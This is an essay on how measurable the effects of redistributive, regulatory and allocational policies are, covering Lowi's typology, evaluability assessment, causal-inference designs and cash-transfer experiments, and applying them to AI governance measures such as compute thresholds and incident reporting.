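# How measurable the effects of different policy types are, and what this means for evaluating AI governance

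## Policy types, evaluability and the comparison every evaluation needs

Policy evaluation is the study of how a government measure works in practice and what difference it makes. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central manual for British officials who commission or conduct evaluations, covers regulations as well as spending programmes and says that all of them should be evaluated proportionately. Some measures are far easier to evaluate than others, and one view is that the type of policy determines which ones.

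How measurable a policy's effects are has become a practical question for AI governance, the laws, standards and public programmes through which governments try to make artificial intelligence safe. Legislators have placed duties on the developers of the largest AI models, required companies to report serious incidents and funded safety research. Evaluators will eventually have to work out whether any of these measures helped.

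### Three types of policy

A redistributive policy moves income or other resources from one group to another, such as a state pension funded by taxes on today's workers. A regulatory policy requires or forbids conduct and enforces those rules, for example by fining drivers who break the speed limit. An allocational policy directs public resources to chosen goods or activities, such as a town library or medical research.

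All of these deliver things that officials can count, but each is meant to achieve something further. An output is what the policy delivers, such as pensions paid, speeding tickets issued or books on the shelves. An outcome is the change policymakers want, such as fewer poor pensioners, fewer road deaths or more people reading. Counting outputs takes little extra work, because officials have to pay the pensions and issue the tickets anyway. But the counts can be hard to interpret. The number of speeding tickets may rise because the police are working harder or because more people are speeding, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

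The UK government similarly distinguishes process evaluations from impact evaluations. A process evaluation examines whether officials are delivering a policy as planned, which can largely be judged by counting outputs. An impact evaluation has to establish what changed, by how much, and how far the policy caused the change, which is the hardest part.

### Lowi's four types, and where "allocational" comes from

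The best-known way of sorting policies comes from the American political scientist Theodore Lowi, who was not interested in how measurable they were. *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (Lowi, 1972) starts from the assumption that "policies determine politics", meaning that the kind of policy at stake shapes who fights over it and how. Because governments coerce, Lowi sorted policies by two features of their coercion. The first is whether it is immediate or remote. A subsidy's coercion is remote, for example, because its only coercive element is the tax that pays for it. The second is whether the coercion applies to the conduct of individuals or to the environment in which they act.

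| Type | Coercion | Works through | Lowi's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Remote | Individual conduct | Nineteenth-century land policies, tariffs, subsidies |
| Regulatory | Immediate | Individual conduct | Rules against substandard goods, unfair competition and fraudulent advertising |
| Redistributive | Immediate | Environment of conduct | Central-bank controls of credit, progressive income tax, social security |
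| Constituent | Remote | Environment of conduct | Reapportionment of seats, setting up a new agency, propaganda |

Lowi used the scheme to explain, for example, why Congress could dominate passive presidents for most of the nineteenth century. The federal government then dealt mainly with land, tariffs and shipping subsidies, and legislators could settle such distributive matters by trading votes. His theory is about political conflict and doesn't predict whether anyone could measure a tariff's effects.

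One of Lowi's illustrations bears on measurement, though he didn't intend it to. He observed that a small change in the central bank's discount rate can alter his own willingness to invest, even though no official needs to know he exists. Such a policy has no list of recipients, so an evaluator can't compare the people it reached with the people it missed. But policies of the same type can leave very different records. The progressive income tax is in the same cell of the table, and a tax office has a file on every taxpayer.

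Lowi's 1964 scheme had three policy types, and he added constituent policy as the fourth in 1967 (Kellow 2015, *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*, conference draft). Kellow thinks it does not belong there, because founding an agency is not an alternative to regulating, redistributing or handing out benefits; the agency may later do any of these. That seems right, and it is a reason to leave constituent policy out of a comparison of effects, because what a new AI safety agency achieves depends on what it does after it is founded.

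Lowi's "distributive" is the nearest match to "allocational", but "allocational" comes from economics. In *Public Expenditures*, Richard Musgrave gave the public budget three functions, which were allocation, distribution and stabilisation (evening out inflation and unemployment). By allocation he meant dividing resources between private wants and "social" wants. A social good is one that people consume jointly, such as national defence or the removal of smog, and markets undersupply it because people can enjoy it without paying.

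The political scientist Paul Peterson, who drew on both men, gave the word a narrower meaning in *City Limits* (1981), his study of American local government. He classed city spending as developmental if it helped the local economy, redistributive if it hurt it, and allocational if it was neutral. *Who or What Governs* (Hajnal and Trounstine, 2010) follows this usage and treats allocational spending as a city's housekeeping: police, fire protection, parks, sewers and rubbish. Research funding fits Musgrave's broad sense much better than Peterson's narrow one, because governments often fund research in the hope of growth, and Peterson would probably have classed such spending as developmental.

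### Real programmes mix types

People who have tried to use these categories tend to find them hard to apply. Ferejohn (1985), in *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'*, wrote that he found the scheme attractive but "could never really decide where to draw the lines". The agencies that interested him, especially the older ones, always seemed to run several types of policy at once. A single subject can also move from one type to another. Kellow notes that Lowi himself classed the American tariff act of 1930 as distributive and the trade act of 1962 as regulatory. Musgrave, who wanted separate budgets for allocation and distribution, granted that the two could not be completely separated. Cheap public housing, for example, both helps the poor and influences what they consume.

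Hajnal and Trounstine ran into this problem when they classified the spending of more than 7,000 American cities. They found no agreed rule for assigning programmes to types. They counted education as redistribution, although they conceded that it fitted badly there because better-off families use schools too. Education made up half of all redistributive spending. They left 47 per cent of city spending out of the main analysis because it fitted none of the three categories well enough. They then repeated the analysis without the doubtful items, and again for each kind of spending separately, and the results mostly held.

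The remedy depends on a budget having line items, and statutes are harder to take apart. One AI law might impose testing duties, set up a reporting system and fund a research centre, and a single judgement of how measurable the law's effects are would hide the differences between these provisions. Claims about how measurable a policy type is therefore make more sense when they refer to single provisions.

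### What makes a policy evaluable

Evaluability is how far an evaluator can assess a policy's effects reliably and credibly. This wording is based on a definition shared by aid agencies, which Davies (2013) adopted in *Planning Evaluability Assessments*, a literature review for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry. *When to evaluate* (2018), the British guidance for public health practitioners, distinguishes three senses of evaluability: in principle, in practice and in relation to utility.

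An example from *Evidence-Based Policy* (Khosrowi, 2021) shows the difference between them. Suppose a council puts lockable gates across the alleys behind people's houses to reduce burglary. The scheme is evaluable in principle if someone can give a clear and plausible account of how gates stop burglars. It is evaluable in practice if the police record burglaries street by street and the council can afford to get the records. An evaluation has utility if the council would act on the result. A scheme can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, the police may keep excellent burglary records, but an evaluation would have little utility if the council has already ordered gates for every alley and will not reconsider.

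The habit of checking these things beforehand grew out of evaluations of the large programmes that the US government launched in the 1960s against poverty, poor schooling and bad housing. The evaluations, which the government paid for, found little effect and gave managers little they could use. Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, explain that many programmes had goals that nobody could measure, or no evident logic connecting their activities to the results they promised, and that sometimes evaluators could not even identify the official in charge.

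In 1979, Joseph Wholey proposed the evaluability assessment, a smaller study that comes before the evaluation. The assessors first ask the programme's managers and the policymakers above them what they expect the programme to achieve and what they need to know about it. Next they look at how the programme actually runs, which may not match the paperwork. They then judge how likely its activities are to produce measurable progress towards its objectives, and how likely the managers are to use the findings. The assessment should produce an agreed set of objectives, side effects and performance indicators, and options for changing the programme or the way managers use information about it.

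M. F. Smith later turned this into ten steps. As Trevisan and Huang summarise them, a working group of seven to nine people fixes its purpose, draws a boundary around the programme and reads the documents. It writes a programme theory, an account of how resources and activities should lead to results. It interviews the people with a stake in the programme, describes how they see it and notes where they disagree. Finally, it judges whether the theory is plausible, makes recommendations and plans what happens next, which may be a full evaluation, a redesign or nothing.

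Their worked example is close to the concerns of AI policy. The Georgia Research Alliance paid for research facilities and star professors at six universities in the hope of economic growth. Assessors found in interviews that the universities saw the programme as a way to raise research productivity, while the businesses wanted marketable products. Significant results appeared 7 to 15 years after a partnership began, the links from investment to result were indirect, and the business cycle also affected the outcomes. The assessors still proposed regular light assessments for managers and a comprehensive evaluation for policymakers.

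The benefit of evaluability assessments is uncertain. Davies collected 133 documents on them and found little systematic evidence that they work. He supports them mainly because they take little time, about five days for a desk study, so a modest improvement in the later evaluation is enough to justify them. He also advises readers to treat a low evaluability score as a measure of difficulty, not a final verdict. That advice applies to AI laws too, since he says assessors can examine legislation.

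### The missing half of every comparison

Even when a policy has clear goals and good records, the hardest part of evaluating it is estimating what would have happened without it. This is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. To find out whether gates reduced burglary, for example, evaluators have to compare the number of burglaries that happened with the number that would have happened without the gates.

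Statisticians write the problem down in terms of potential outcomes. Take a unit, which may be a person, a firm or, here, a street. Let Y(1) be its outcome with the policy and Y(0) its outcome without it, all else equal. The effect of the policy on that unit is

Y(1) − Y(0).

A street either has a gate this year or it does not, so an evaluator can observe only one of the two numbers. Khosrowi calls this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

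The obvious way out is to compare streets that have gates with streets that don't. Suppose the gated streets average 4 burglaries a year and the ungated ones 7. The gap of 3 looks like the effect. But perhaps the residents who asked for gates were already more watchful, and their streets would have had only 5 burglaries anyway. Then the gates prevented 1 burglary per street, and the other 2 were a head start. In general, writing E for an average:

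E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] + (E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]).

The left side is the observed gap. The first term on the right is the average effect on the treated units, and the bracket is the difference that would have existed without the policy. Comparing the same streets before and after the gates went up is no more reliable, because the police may have changed their patrols in the meantime. Research designs are ways to eliminate or estimate the bracketed difference.

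In a randomised trial, the evaluator decides by lot which streets get gates. Watchful and careless streets are then equally likely to get them, so the bracket is zero on average and the difference between the two group means estimates the effect. This assumes that only the lot decides which group a street is in, and that one street's gate doesn't affect burglaries on other streets. Either assumption can fail. Khosrowi points out that quiet streets might find gates a nuisance and drop out, which would make the gates look better than they are. Burglars might also avoid the whole district, including the streets without gates. This spillover, an effect on units outside the treated group, would make the gates look worse. Even a faultless lottery balances the groups only on average, so a single trial with a dozen streets can have very unbalanced groups.

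Difference-in-differences does not require a lottery. The evaluator measures both groups before and after the policy and compares the changes. If burglaries on gated streets fell from 8 to 5 while those on ungated streets fell from 7 to 6, the estimated effect is (5 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −2. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without gates, burglaries on the gated streets would also have fallen by 1. Evaluators usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove that it held in the year being evaluated. If the council chose its streets because burglary there had just spiked, some of the fall would have happened without the gates.

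Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off that determines who gets a policy. Say the council gates the alleys on every street where the police recorded 10 or more burglaries last year. Streets with 10 and streets with 9 are probably much alike, but only the first group gets gates, so a sudden difference in later burglaries at the cut-off is evidence of an effect. This reasoning depends on nothing else changing abruptly at the cut-off and on units being unable to place themselves precisely on the side they prefer. If residents could report a doubtful tenth burglary to qualify, the two groups would no longer be alike. The method also needs many streets near the cut-off, and it estimates the effect only for those streets, so it provides little evidence about the effect on a street with 40 burglaries.

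In all of these designs, the evaluator estimates the missing Y(0) from units that the policy did not treat. When a policy reaches everyone on the same day, there are no untreated units to use. The UK government also recognises theory-based impact evaluation, in which evaluators check whether the evidence fits the chain of causes that the policy relies on. This can make an effect more or less believable, but it is a weaker basis for estimating its size.

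### Three AI policies and their types

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply to an AI model or its developer. It serves as a trigger in regulatory policy by determining who has duties, and any benefit comes from those duties.

An incident-reporting mandate requires companies to tell an authority when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. It is also a kind of regulation, one that produces information.

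Public funding for AI safety research is an allocational policy. It pays people to find out how AI systems fail and how to make them more reliable and easier to control.

None of these AI policies is redistributive. A research grant moves taxpayers' money to a laboratory, but the government is buying research and would not judge the grant by whether the laboratory's staff were better off. Lessons from evaluating pensions and cash benefits therefore apply to these policies by analogy at best.

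These types are broad, so two regulatory policies may have little in common for an evaluator. Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, objected that Lowi's scheme left out whether people comply with a policy or make use of it. They sorted policies by whether they try to change behaviour through authority, incentives, added capacity, persuasion, or learning where a problem is still poorly understood. Under this scheme, the duties that apply above a compute threshold rely on authority and the threat of sanctions. A reporting mandate relies on the same means, but its purpose is learning. Research funding combines incentives with added capacity.

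With this finer sorting, an evaluator can identify whose behaviour has to change for each policy to have an effect. Developers above the threshold must test and secure their models in ways they otherwise would not, companies must report failures they might have kept quiet about, and researchers must do safety work that nobody else would have paid for. The numbers of registered models, filed reports and paid grants are outputs, and they can all rise without any of these changes in behaviour.

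## The view that a policy's type decides how measurable its effects are

The strongest form of this view is that redistributive policies are the easiest to evaluate, regulatory policies are harder, and allocational policies are the hardest. A cash benefit goes to thousands of people on a list, and an evaluator can look up their incomes a year later. A safety rule may bind only a dozen firms, all from the same day, and is meant to prevent accidents that were already rare. A research budget pays for discoveries that may take decades or never come, and that anyone can use once they are made.

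No author seems to have defended this ranking as a whole. Its parts come from economists, regulatory scholars and evaluators, each writing about one kind of policy or one research method. Together, their arguments make a serious case for it.

### Six arguments for the ranking

The simplest argument is that some types of policy give evaluators more cases to study than others. Governments pay benefits to people or households, so even a small scheme has hundreds of recipients to study. Regulators often deal with a whole firm, industry or region at once. *Regulatory field experiments* (2012), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, gives the example of Los Angeles, which has a special status under the US Clean Air Act because its air is too dirty. Millions of people breathe that air, but Los Angeles is only one case for an evaluator who compares places with and without the status.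 A national research programme is also one case, unless the evaluator can compare the projects within it.

Effects are also easier to measure when the evaluator knows who the recipients are and all of them receive the policy. Cash has an advantage here, according to an article in IZA World of Labor, a reference work on employment policy. Everyone assigned to a scheme that changes people's budgets directly, such as an earnings subsidy, usually gets it. With a service such as a training course, some people never attend, and some of the control group find a similar course elsewhere.

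In the article's example, a course raises anyone's outcome by 10, from 100 to 110. In the treatment group 60 per cent attend, and in the control group 20 per cent attend a close substitute. The group averages are then 106 and 102, so the evaluator must divide the difference of 4 by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to recover the effect of 10. If the course helps some people more than others, this estimate applies only to those whose attendance depended on the draw. Regulation has a related problem, because firms may ignore a rule and nobody can identify the people it protects, such as the workers who avoided losing fingers because of a rule about machine guards.

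The way a policy is assigned also affects how measurable its effects are. *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (Ravallion 2020), a critique of the preference for randomised trials in development economics, describes impact evaluation as centred on "assigned programs", which some members of a well-defined population get and others do not. It adds that trials are not feasible for many of the things governments do. Cash fits the description well, because a charity with money for 1,000 of its 3,000 applicants can choose among them by lottery. Rules, however, tend to be applied where there is already a problem. Los Angeles got its status because of its pollution, so a simple comparison with cleaner cities could make the rules look harmful, just as cities with more police often have more crime. Research funders create the opposite bias when they pick the proposals they expect to succeed.

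Even a public service can be hard to assign in a trial. In an American trial of job training, the evaluators had to contact about 200 of the 600 training centres, and offer them side payments and other concessions, before 16 agreed to take part. For a trial of cash payments, evaluators mainly need a way to find people and send them money.

Outcomes also appear at different speeds. A payment raises the recipient's income on the day it arrives. Cleaner air can take years, and research can take longer still, as with the Georgia Research Alliance. Checking for results at an early deadline can therefore reveal little about a policy's effects. In *Budget and Performance Integration and the Program Assessment Rating Tool*, a chapter of the US budget for 2005, the White House budget office asked whether federal HIV research was on track to produce a vaccine by 2010. No vaccine arrived by then, but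 this did not show that the research was worthless, since work that fails to produce a vaccine may still improve treatment.

People also have to agree on what to measure. Income and hours of work have familiar units, but regulators often don't specify how their rules should be measured. Peacock, Miller and Perez (2016), in *Public Interest Comment to the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking*, cite Miller's earlier finding that only a third of the high-impact US rules of 2014 named measurable metrics for judging them later. Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, similarly found that for most environmental policies there was no solid answer to whether they worked.

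This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a missing evaluation may only mean that nobody tried to do one. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How do you know if a regulation worked* (2026), written for British departments that have to review their own rules, notes that they often already hold much of the data they would need. Research lacks an agreed measure, which is harder to fix. Papers and patents are easy to count, but they are outputs rather than effects, and experts can disagree for years about which of them mattered.

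The last argument concerns spillovers. A firm that spends money on compliance may lose customers to a rival that the rule exempts, which changes the rival's results too. Effects on outsiders are often the whole purpose of allocational policy. If everyone benefits from one of Musgrave's social goods, such as national defence, nobody is left to serve as a control group.

The table gives a rough score for each type on each condition. "Good" means that the condition usually helps the evaluator.

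| Condition | Redistributive | Regulatory | Allocational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many units | Good: people or households | Often poor: firms, industries, regions | Poor for a whole programme, fair for single projects |
| Identifiable recipients | Good: payment lists | Fair: known firms, anonymous beneficiaries | Fair: known grantees, unknown later users |
| Assignable treatment | Good for pilots, poor for national taxes | Often poor: rules follow problems | Fair: funders could draw lots but prefer to choose |
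| Early outcomes | Good for income and work, poor for children's later lives | Fair | Poor for research, good for routine services |
| Agreed measure | Good | Fair | Poor for research, fair for routine services |
| Few spillovers | Fair in a small pilot, poor at full scale | Often poor | Poor: wide benefits are often the aim |

The effects of redistribution are the easiest to measure, at least in small pilots. The order of regulation and research funding is less clear. Research funding scores worse on timing and measures, but a funder with hundreds of similar applications has more units to compare than a regulator with six firms. Adding up the scores would not settle the order, because a serious failure on one criterion can ruin an otherwise sound evaluation.

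### Why the number of units matters

Statistics gives the argument about numbers a precise form. Suppose an evaluator puts n units in each of two groups at random, and the outcome varies between units with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far a typical unit is from the average. Even if the policy does nothing, the two group averages will differ a little by chance. The usual size of this chance difference is its standard error:

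√(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n).

Evaluators conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone produces a difference that large only 5 per cent of the time. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to find, is therefore about

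(1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) = 2.8σ√(2/n).

The smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 0.13σ with 1,000 people in each group and 1.6σ with six firms in each group. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.13σ moves a unit from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile, while an effect of 1.6σ moves it to about the 95th. The larger study can therefore detect a small improvement, but the smaller one would probably miss all but a very large one. The formula also understates the figure for the smaller study, which rises to about 1.8σ after allowing for the evaluator having to estimate σ from so few firms.

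Because the minimum detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many units. Poor attendance also increases the sample needed. In the training example, the visible effect shrank to 0.4 of its true size, so the evaluator would need 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many people to detect it. A government cannot create more firms to make its evaluation more precise, though the evaluator may gain some precision by measuring the same firms repeatedly or by accounting for how they differed beforehand.

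A study can include many people but few independent units. Suppose a policy covers whole towns, and an evaluator studies 1,000 people per group, with 100 in each of 10 towns. People in the same town share a local economy, so they tend to have similar outcomes. If a proportion ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between towns, and each town contributes m people, the variance of the comparison grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.05, this is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 1,000 people then provide only as much information as about 168 independent people, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.13σ to about 0.31σ.

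Large groups do not rule out chance differences either. Ravallion describes a Danish trial in which researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups and treated neither. Eighteen months later, the difference in death rates between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Results like this should be rare, but an evaluator with a single trial cannot know whether it is one of the rare cases.

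### What the income experiments measured

Redistribution has produced some of the best evidence in policy evaluation, as the ranking implies it should. Between 1968 and 1982, the US government ran four negative income tax experiments: in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. They were the first large randomized trials of a social policy.

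A negative income tax pays a family a guaranteed amount G if it earns nothing and reduces the payment by a fraction t of whatever it earns. If it earns E, it receives

G − tE

until the payment reaches zero at E = G/t. With a guarantee of $10,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, for example, a family that earns $8,000 receives $6,000, and payments stop at $20,000. Below that point, the family keeps only half of every extra dollar it earns, and it can also live on less work than before. Both features could lead people to work less, and the purpose of the experiments was to find out by how much. The researchers randomly assigned families to various combinations of G and t, or to a control group. The samples ranged from about 800 families in the rural experiment to about 4,800 in Seattle and Denver.

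In *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*, Robins (1985) pooled the results. On average, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three, but few people stopped working altogether. Few regulations have estimates this good of their effects on behaviour.

Even with random assignment, the effect on work was hard to measure. Unlike families in the control group, families in the programme had a reason to understate their earnings, because higher reported earnings meant lower payments. Some of the apparent fall in work could therefore have been a fall in reporting. Other outcomes were even harder to measure. Early analyses of the Seattle and Denver experiment found that the payments broke up marriages. In *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income-Maintenance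 Experiment*, Cain and Wissoker (1990) agreed with the earlier researchers about which families had been assigned to which group, but concluded that the payments did not break up marriages.

The experiments also tested something narrower than a national policy. Congdon, Kling and colleagues (2016), in *Social Policy*, classify the New Jersey trial as a "mechanism experiment" because its designers were more interested in how people respond to different tax rates than in any existing programme. A trial like this can support one step in the argument for or against a policy, but the other steps need support from elsewhere.

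A more recent trial shows how much measurement has improved. The OpenResearch study, funded largely by private donors, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. By the formula above, adapted for unequal groups, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8σ√(1/1,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.11σ.

Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, combined surveys with official records and data from a phone app. In the first version of their paper, recipients' income apart from the transfers was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's, their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower, and they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. In a revised version, income was about $2,000 lower and participation 3.9 points lower. The effects were in the same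 direction, but the estimated effect on participation almost doubled, so random assignment does not guarantee exact answers.

Even 3,000 people is not a large sample for effects of this size. If weekly hours of work have a standard deviation of 20, a plausible round figure, then the threshold of 0.11σ is 2.2 hours, and the effect on hours was probably smaller. Good data on people's work before the trial and repeated surveys during it can lower the threshold considerably. A regulator with twelve firms can use the same techniques, but starts from a threshold more than ten times as high.

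The study's results on health were less encouraging. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but that these gains then faded. Physical health did not improve over the three years, and the sample was big enough to rule out fairly small improvements. The study can't show whether the money will affect anyone's health at 60. Finding that out involves the same kind of wait as measuring the effects of a research grant.

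The experiments support the ranking most strongly where a policy's output is close to its intended outcome. The output of a cash transfer is money paid, and one of the intended outcomes is that poor people have more money. Little can go wrong between the two, although people may earn less in response. The output of an air-pollution rule is permits and inspections, which affect people's lungs only through a long chain of events. Some of redistribution's advantage therefore comes from evaluators asking an easier question about it. Much of that advantage disappears when they ask whether cash improves health or keeps families together.

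### The low scores of redistributive programmes in Washington

One large official exercise appears to contradict the ranking. In 2002, the White House budget office began rating federal programmes with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire of about 30 questions. It gave each programme a score out of 100, with 20 points for purpose and design, 10 for planning, 20 for management, and 50 for results. A programme without acceptable performance measures, or without data for them, was usually rated "Results Not Demonstrated". About 40 per cent of the first 400 or so programmes got this rating, and together they cost almost $209 billion.

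Greitens and Joaquin (2010), in *Policy typology and performance measurement*, sorted the programmes rated by PART into Lowi's types. Redistributive programmes scored lower on average than distributive, regulatory or constituent ones. Greitens and Joaquin took this as a weakness in PART, and suggested that future assessments take more account of how hard it is to measure performance in redistributive programmes. If the ranking held for measurement in general, redistributive programmes should have scored highest. Research programmes, which the ranking places last, scored above average.

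The scores are a doubtful measure of evaluability. PART mostly assessed whether a programme had sensible targets and was meeting them, rather than what would have happened without it. Smith and Sweetman, in *Putting the evidence in evidence-based policy*, warn policymakers against accepting this kind of performance management as a substitute for impact evaluation. A research programme can do well on targets that have little to do with discovery. The Department of Energy's scientific computing programme, for example, improved its planning partly by adopting a target of buying supercomputers on time and within budget. The evidence behind the scores was also of mixed quality. Heinrich (2011), in *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, found that most of what health and welfare programmes had submitted was internal and qualitative.

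How a programme is delivered may also explain part of the result. Many American programmes for poor people are block grants, which the federal government pays to states to spend under their own rules. *Budget and Performance Integration and the Program Assessment Rating Tool* treats block grants as a separate category. *National Performance Mandates and Intergovernmental Collaboration* reports that 39 per cent of them were unable to demonstrate results between 2002 and 2005, compared with 24 per cent of all programmes. When each state runs its own version of a scheme and keeps its own records, federal officials may struggle to tell what the scheme achieved, whether or not it is redistributive.

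Some ratings also changed too quickly for policy type to explain the change. The Administration on Aging, which provides services that help old people stay in their own homes, could not measure its impact in the first year of PART. A year later, with its policy type unchanged, it had set goals and produced evidence about its services, and it was rated "Moderately Effective".

PART therefore doesn't rule out that redistribution is the easiest type to study in a trial. But it does count against the strong form of the ranking, because most governments run few trials and depend on routine records, and by that standard American redistributive programmes did worse than the others.

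### Effects that appear only at full scale

The main objection to the ranking is that the trials miss some of the most important effects of redistribution. Smith and Sweetman call the standard methods "partial equilibrium", meaning that they assume a programme affects only its participants. An equilibrium effect is a change in prices, wages or behaviour that appears only when a policy runs at full scale. If every poor household in a town gets $1,000 a month, shops may hire more staff, landlords may raise rents, and employers may have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. A trial that gives money to 1,000 people across two large states will cause almost none of these changes.

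The problem is easy to state in the notation of potential outcomes. Let Y(d, s) be a person's average outcome, where d is 1 if the person receives the money and 0 if not, and s is the share of people around them who receive it. A trial that treats a share s estimates Y(1, s) − Y(0, s). A government that is considering payments for everyone needs to know Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which equals

[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)].

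The second term is the effect on recipients of everybody else getting the money too. The third is the trial's effect on the control group. In a small trial, s and the third term are both close to zero, so the trial estimates the first term accurately. But it provides no information about the second, and a larger sample from the same two states would not help as long as recipients remained a tiny share of the population.

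Evaluators can measure a programme's effects on people outside it by randomising twice. *IZA World of Labor* describes a programme for unemployed workers in which evaluators randomly chose what share of eligible people to serve in each local labour market, and then which individuals to serve. A jobseeker who has learned to write a better application may take a vacancy that someone else would have filled. If so, the gap between participants and non-participants widens as more people take part, although total employment may hardly change. The article reports that effects on outsiders can be large enough to reverse the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis, but calls the evidence limited.

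In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues applied this idea to redistribution in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly made one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area with 653 villages. The researchers randomised which villages received transfers and whether one-third or two-thirds of the villages in each group did. The money was worth over 15 per cent of the local economy's annual output, enough to have detectable effects in shops and markets.

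Recipients spent more and owned more, as expected. Households that received nothing also spent considerably more, because the recipients' money reached local businesses and their workers. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. The researchers estimated that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50.

An ordinary trial would have missed much of this. Suppose that transfers raise recipients' spending by $300 and their neighbours' spending by $200. An evaluator who used the neighbours as a control group would subtract their gain from the recipients' and report an effect of $100. The Kenyan design avoids this error by comparing areas with different saturations, but it required hundreds of villages and a donor willing to let researchers decide where the money went. The result also may not hold elsewhere. Kenyan businesses apparently had spare capacity and could sell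 more without raising prices much. In an expensive city with a housing shortage, much of the money might go to higher rents.

Researchers have estimated the effects of Alaska's cash payments without a trial. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of its oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, used the synthetic control method, which here meant comparing Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble it before the payments began. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Their explanation is that people who receive money want to work slightly less, while the spending creates enough local jobs to compensate. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market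 Outcomes*, used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size and also found evidence of both effects.

These findings are compatible with the OpenResearch results. Statewide employment can stay steady even if each recipient, considered alone, would choose to work less. The dividend is also much smaller than $12,000 a year, so the two policies might have different effects.

But the Alaskan evidence is much less secure than evidence from a trial. Although Alaska has hundreds of thousands of residents, it is only one unit in the comparison, as Los Angeles is in evaluations of clean-air rules. A shock to Alaska's economy in the 1980s that the comparison states did not share, such as a swing in the price of oil, could hide or mimic an effect of the dividend. Evaluators of redistribution must therefore choose between comparing individuals, which gives them many units but misses the equilibrium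 effects, and comparing whole economies, which captures those effects but leaves very few units.

Ravallion argues more generally that a biased study can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. One common way to judge an estimate is its mean squared error, which equals the square of its bias plus its variance. An unbiased study with a standard deviation of 3 has a mean squared error of 9. A study with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, so it will be closer to the truth on average. A small trial that gives an unbiased estimate for its own participants may give a badly biased one for a national programme. A flawed study of Alaska might be a better guide to the national programme, though nobody can calculate its bias in advance.

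This evidence covers only the effects of paying out money. A government that redistributes money also has to collect it, and people may respond to higher taxes by working less, moving away or hiding income. None of the recent studies measured these responses. Donors paid for the transfers in Kenya and for most of those in Texas and Illinois, and Alaska used oil money. The federal budget funded the payments in the negative income tax experiments, but nobody raised taxes on a comparable group of richer households to measure their response.

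The trials have measured only the effects of receiving money, not the effects of raising it. This is a large omission, because paying $1,000 a month to 100 million adults would cost $1.2 trillion a year. Economists do study tax changes, but these usually apply to everyone in an income bracket or a state at the same time, so the research faces many of the problems of evaluating a regulation.

### What is left of the ranking

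Despite these objections, the short-run effects of a small cash transfer on recipients' income, work and spending are probably among the easiest effects in public policy to measure. An evaluator can find thousands of people, choose at random who gets the money, be sure that they receive it and see results within a year. Evaluators of regulation or research funding rarely have all of these advantages.

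The claim does not hold for all redistributive policies. Lowi also counted central-bank controls of credit as redistributive, and they have no list of recipients. A national pension reform that starts everywhere on the same day is nearly as hard to evaluate, because it leaves no control group. Conversely, the effects of some regulation are easier to measure. A regulator who inspects thousands of small restaurants has many units to compare, knows their names and addresses, and can choose which to visit first.

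The ranking of regulation relative to allocation has even less support. It depends heavily on treating research as the typical allocational policy. Rubbish collection is also allocational in Peterson's sense, and its effects are visible within a week. Research deserves its low position because its effects take a long time to appear and have no agreed measure, but these problems come from research itself and would be just as serious if a government legally required firms to do the research.

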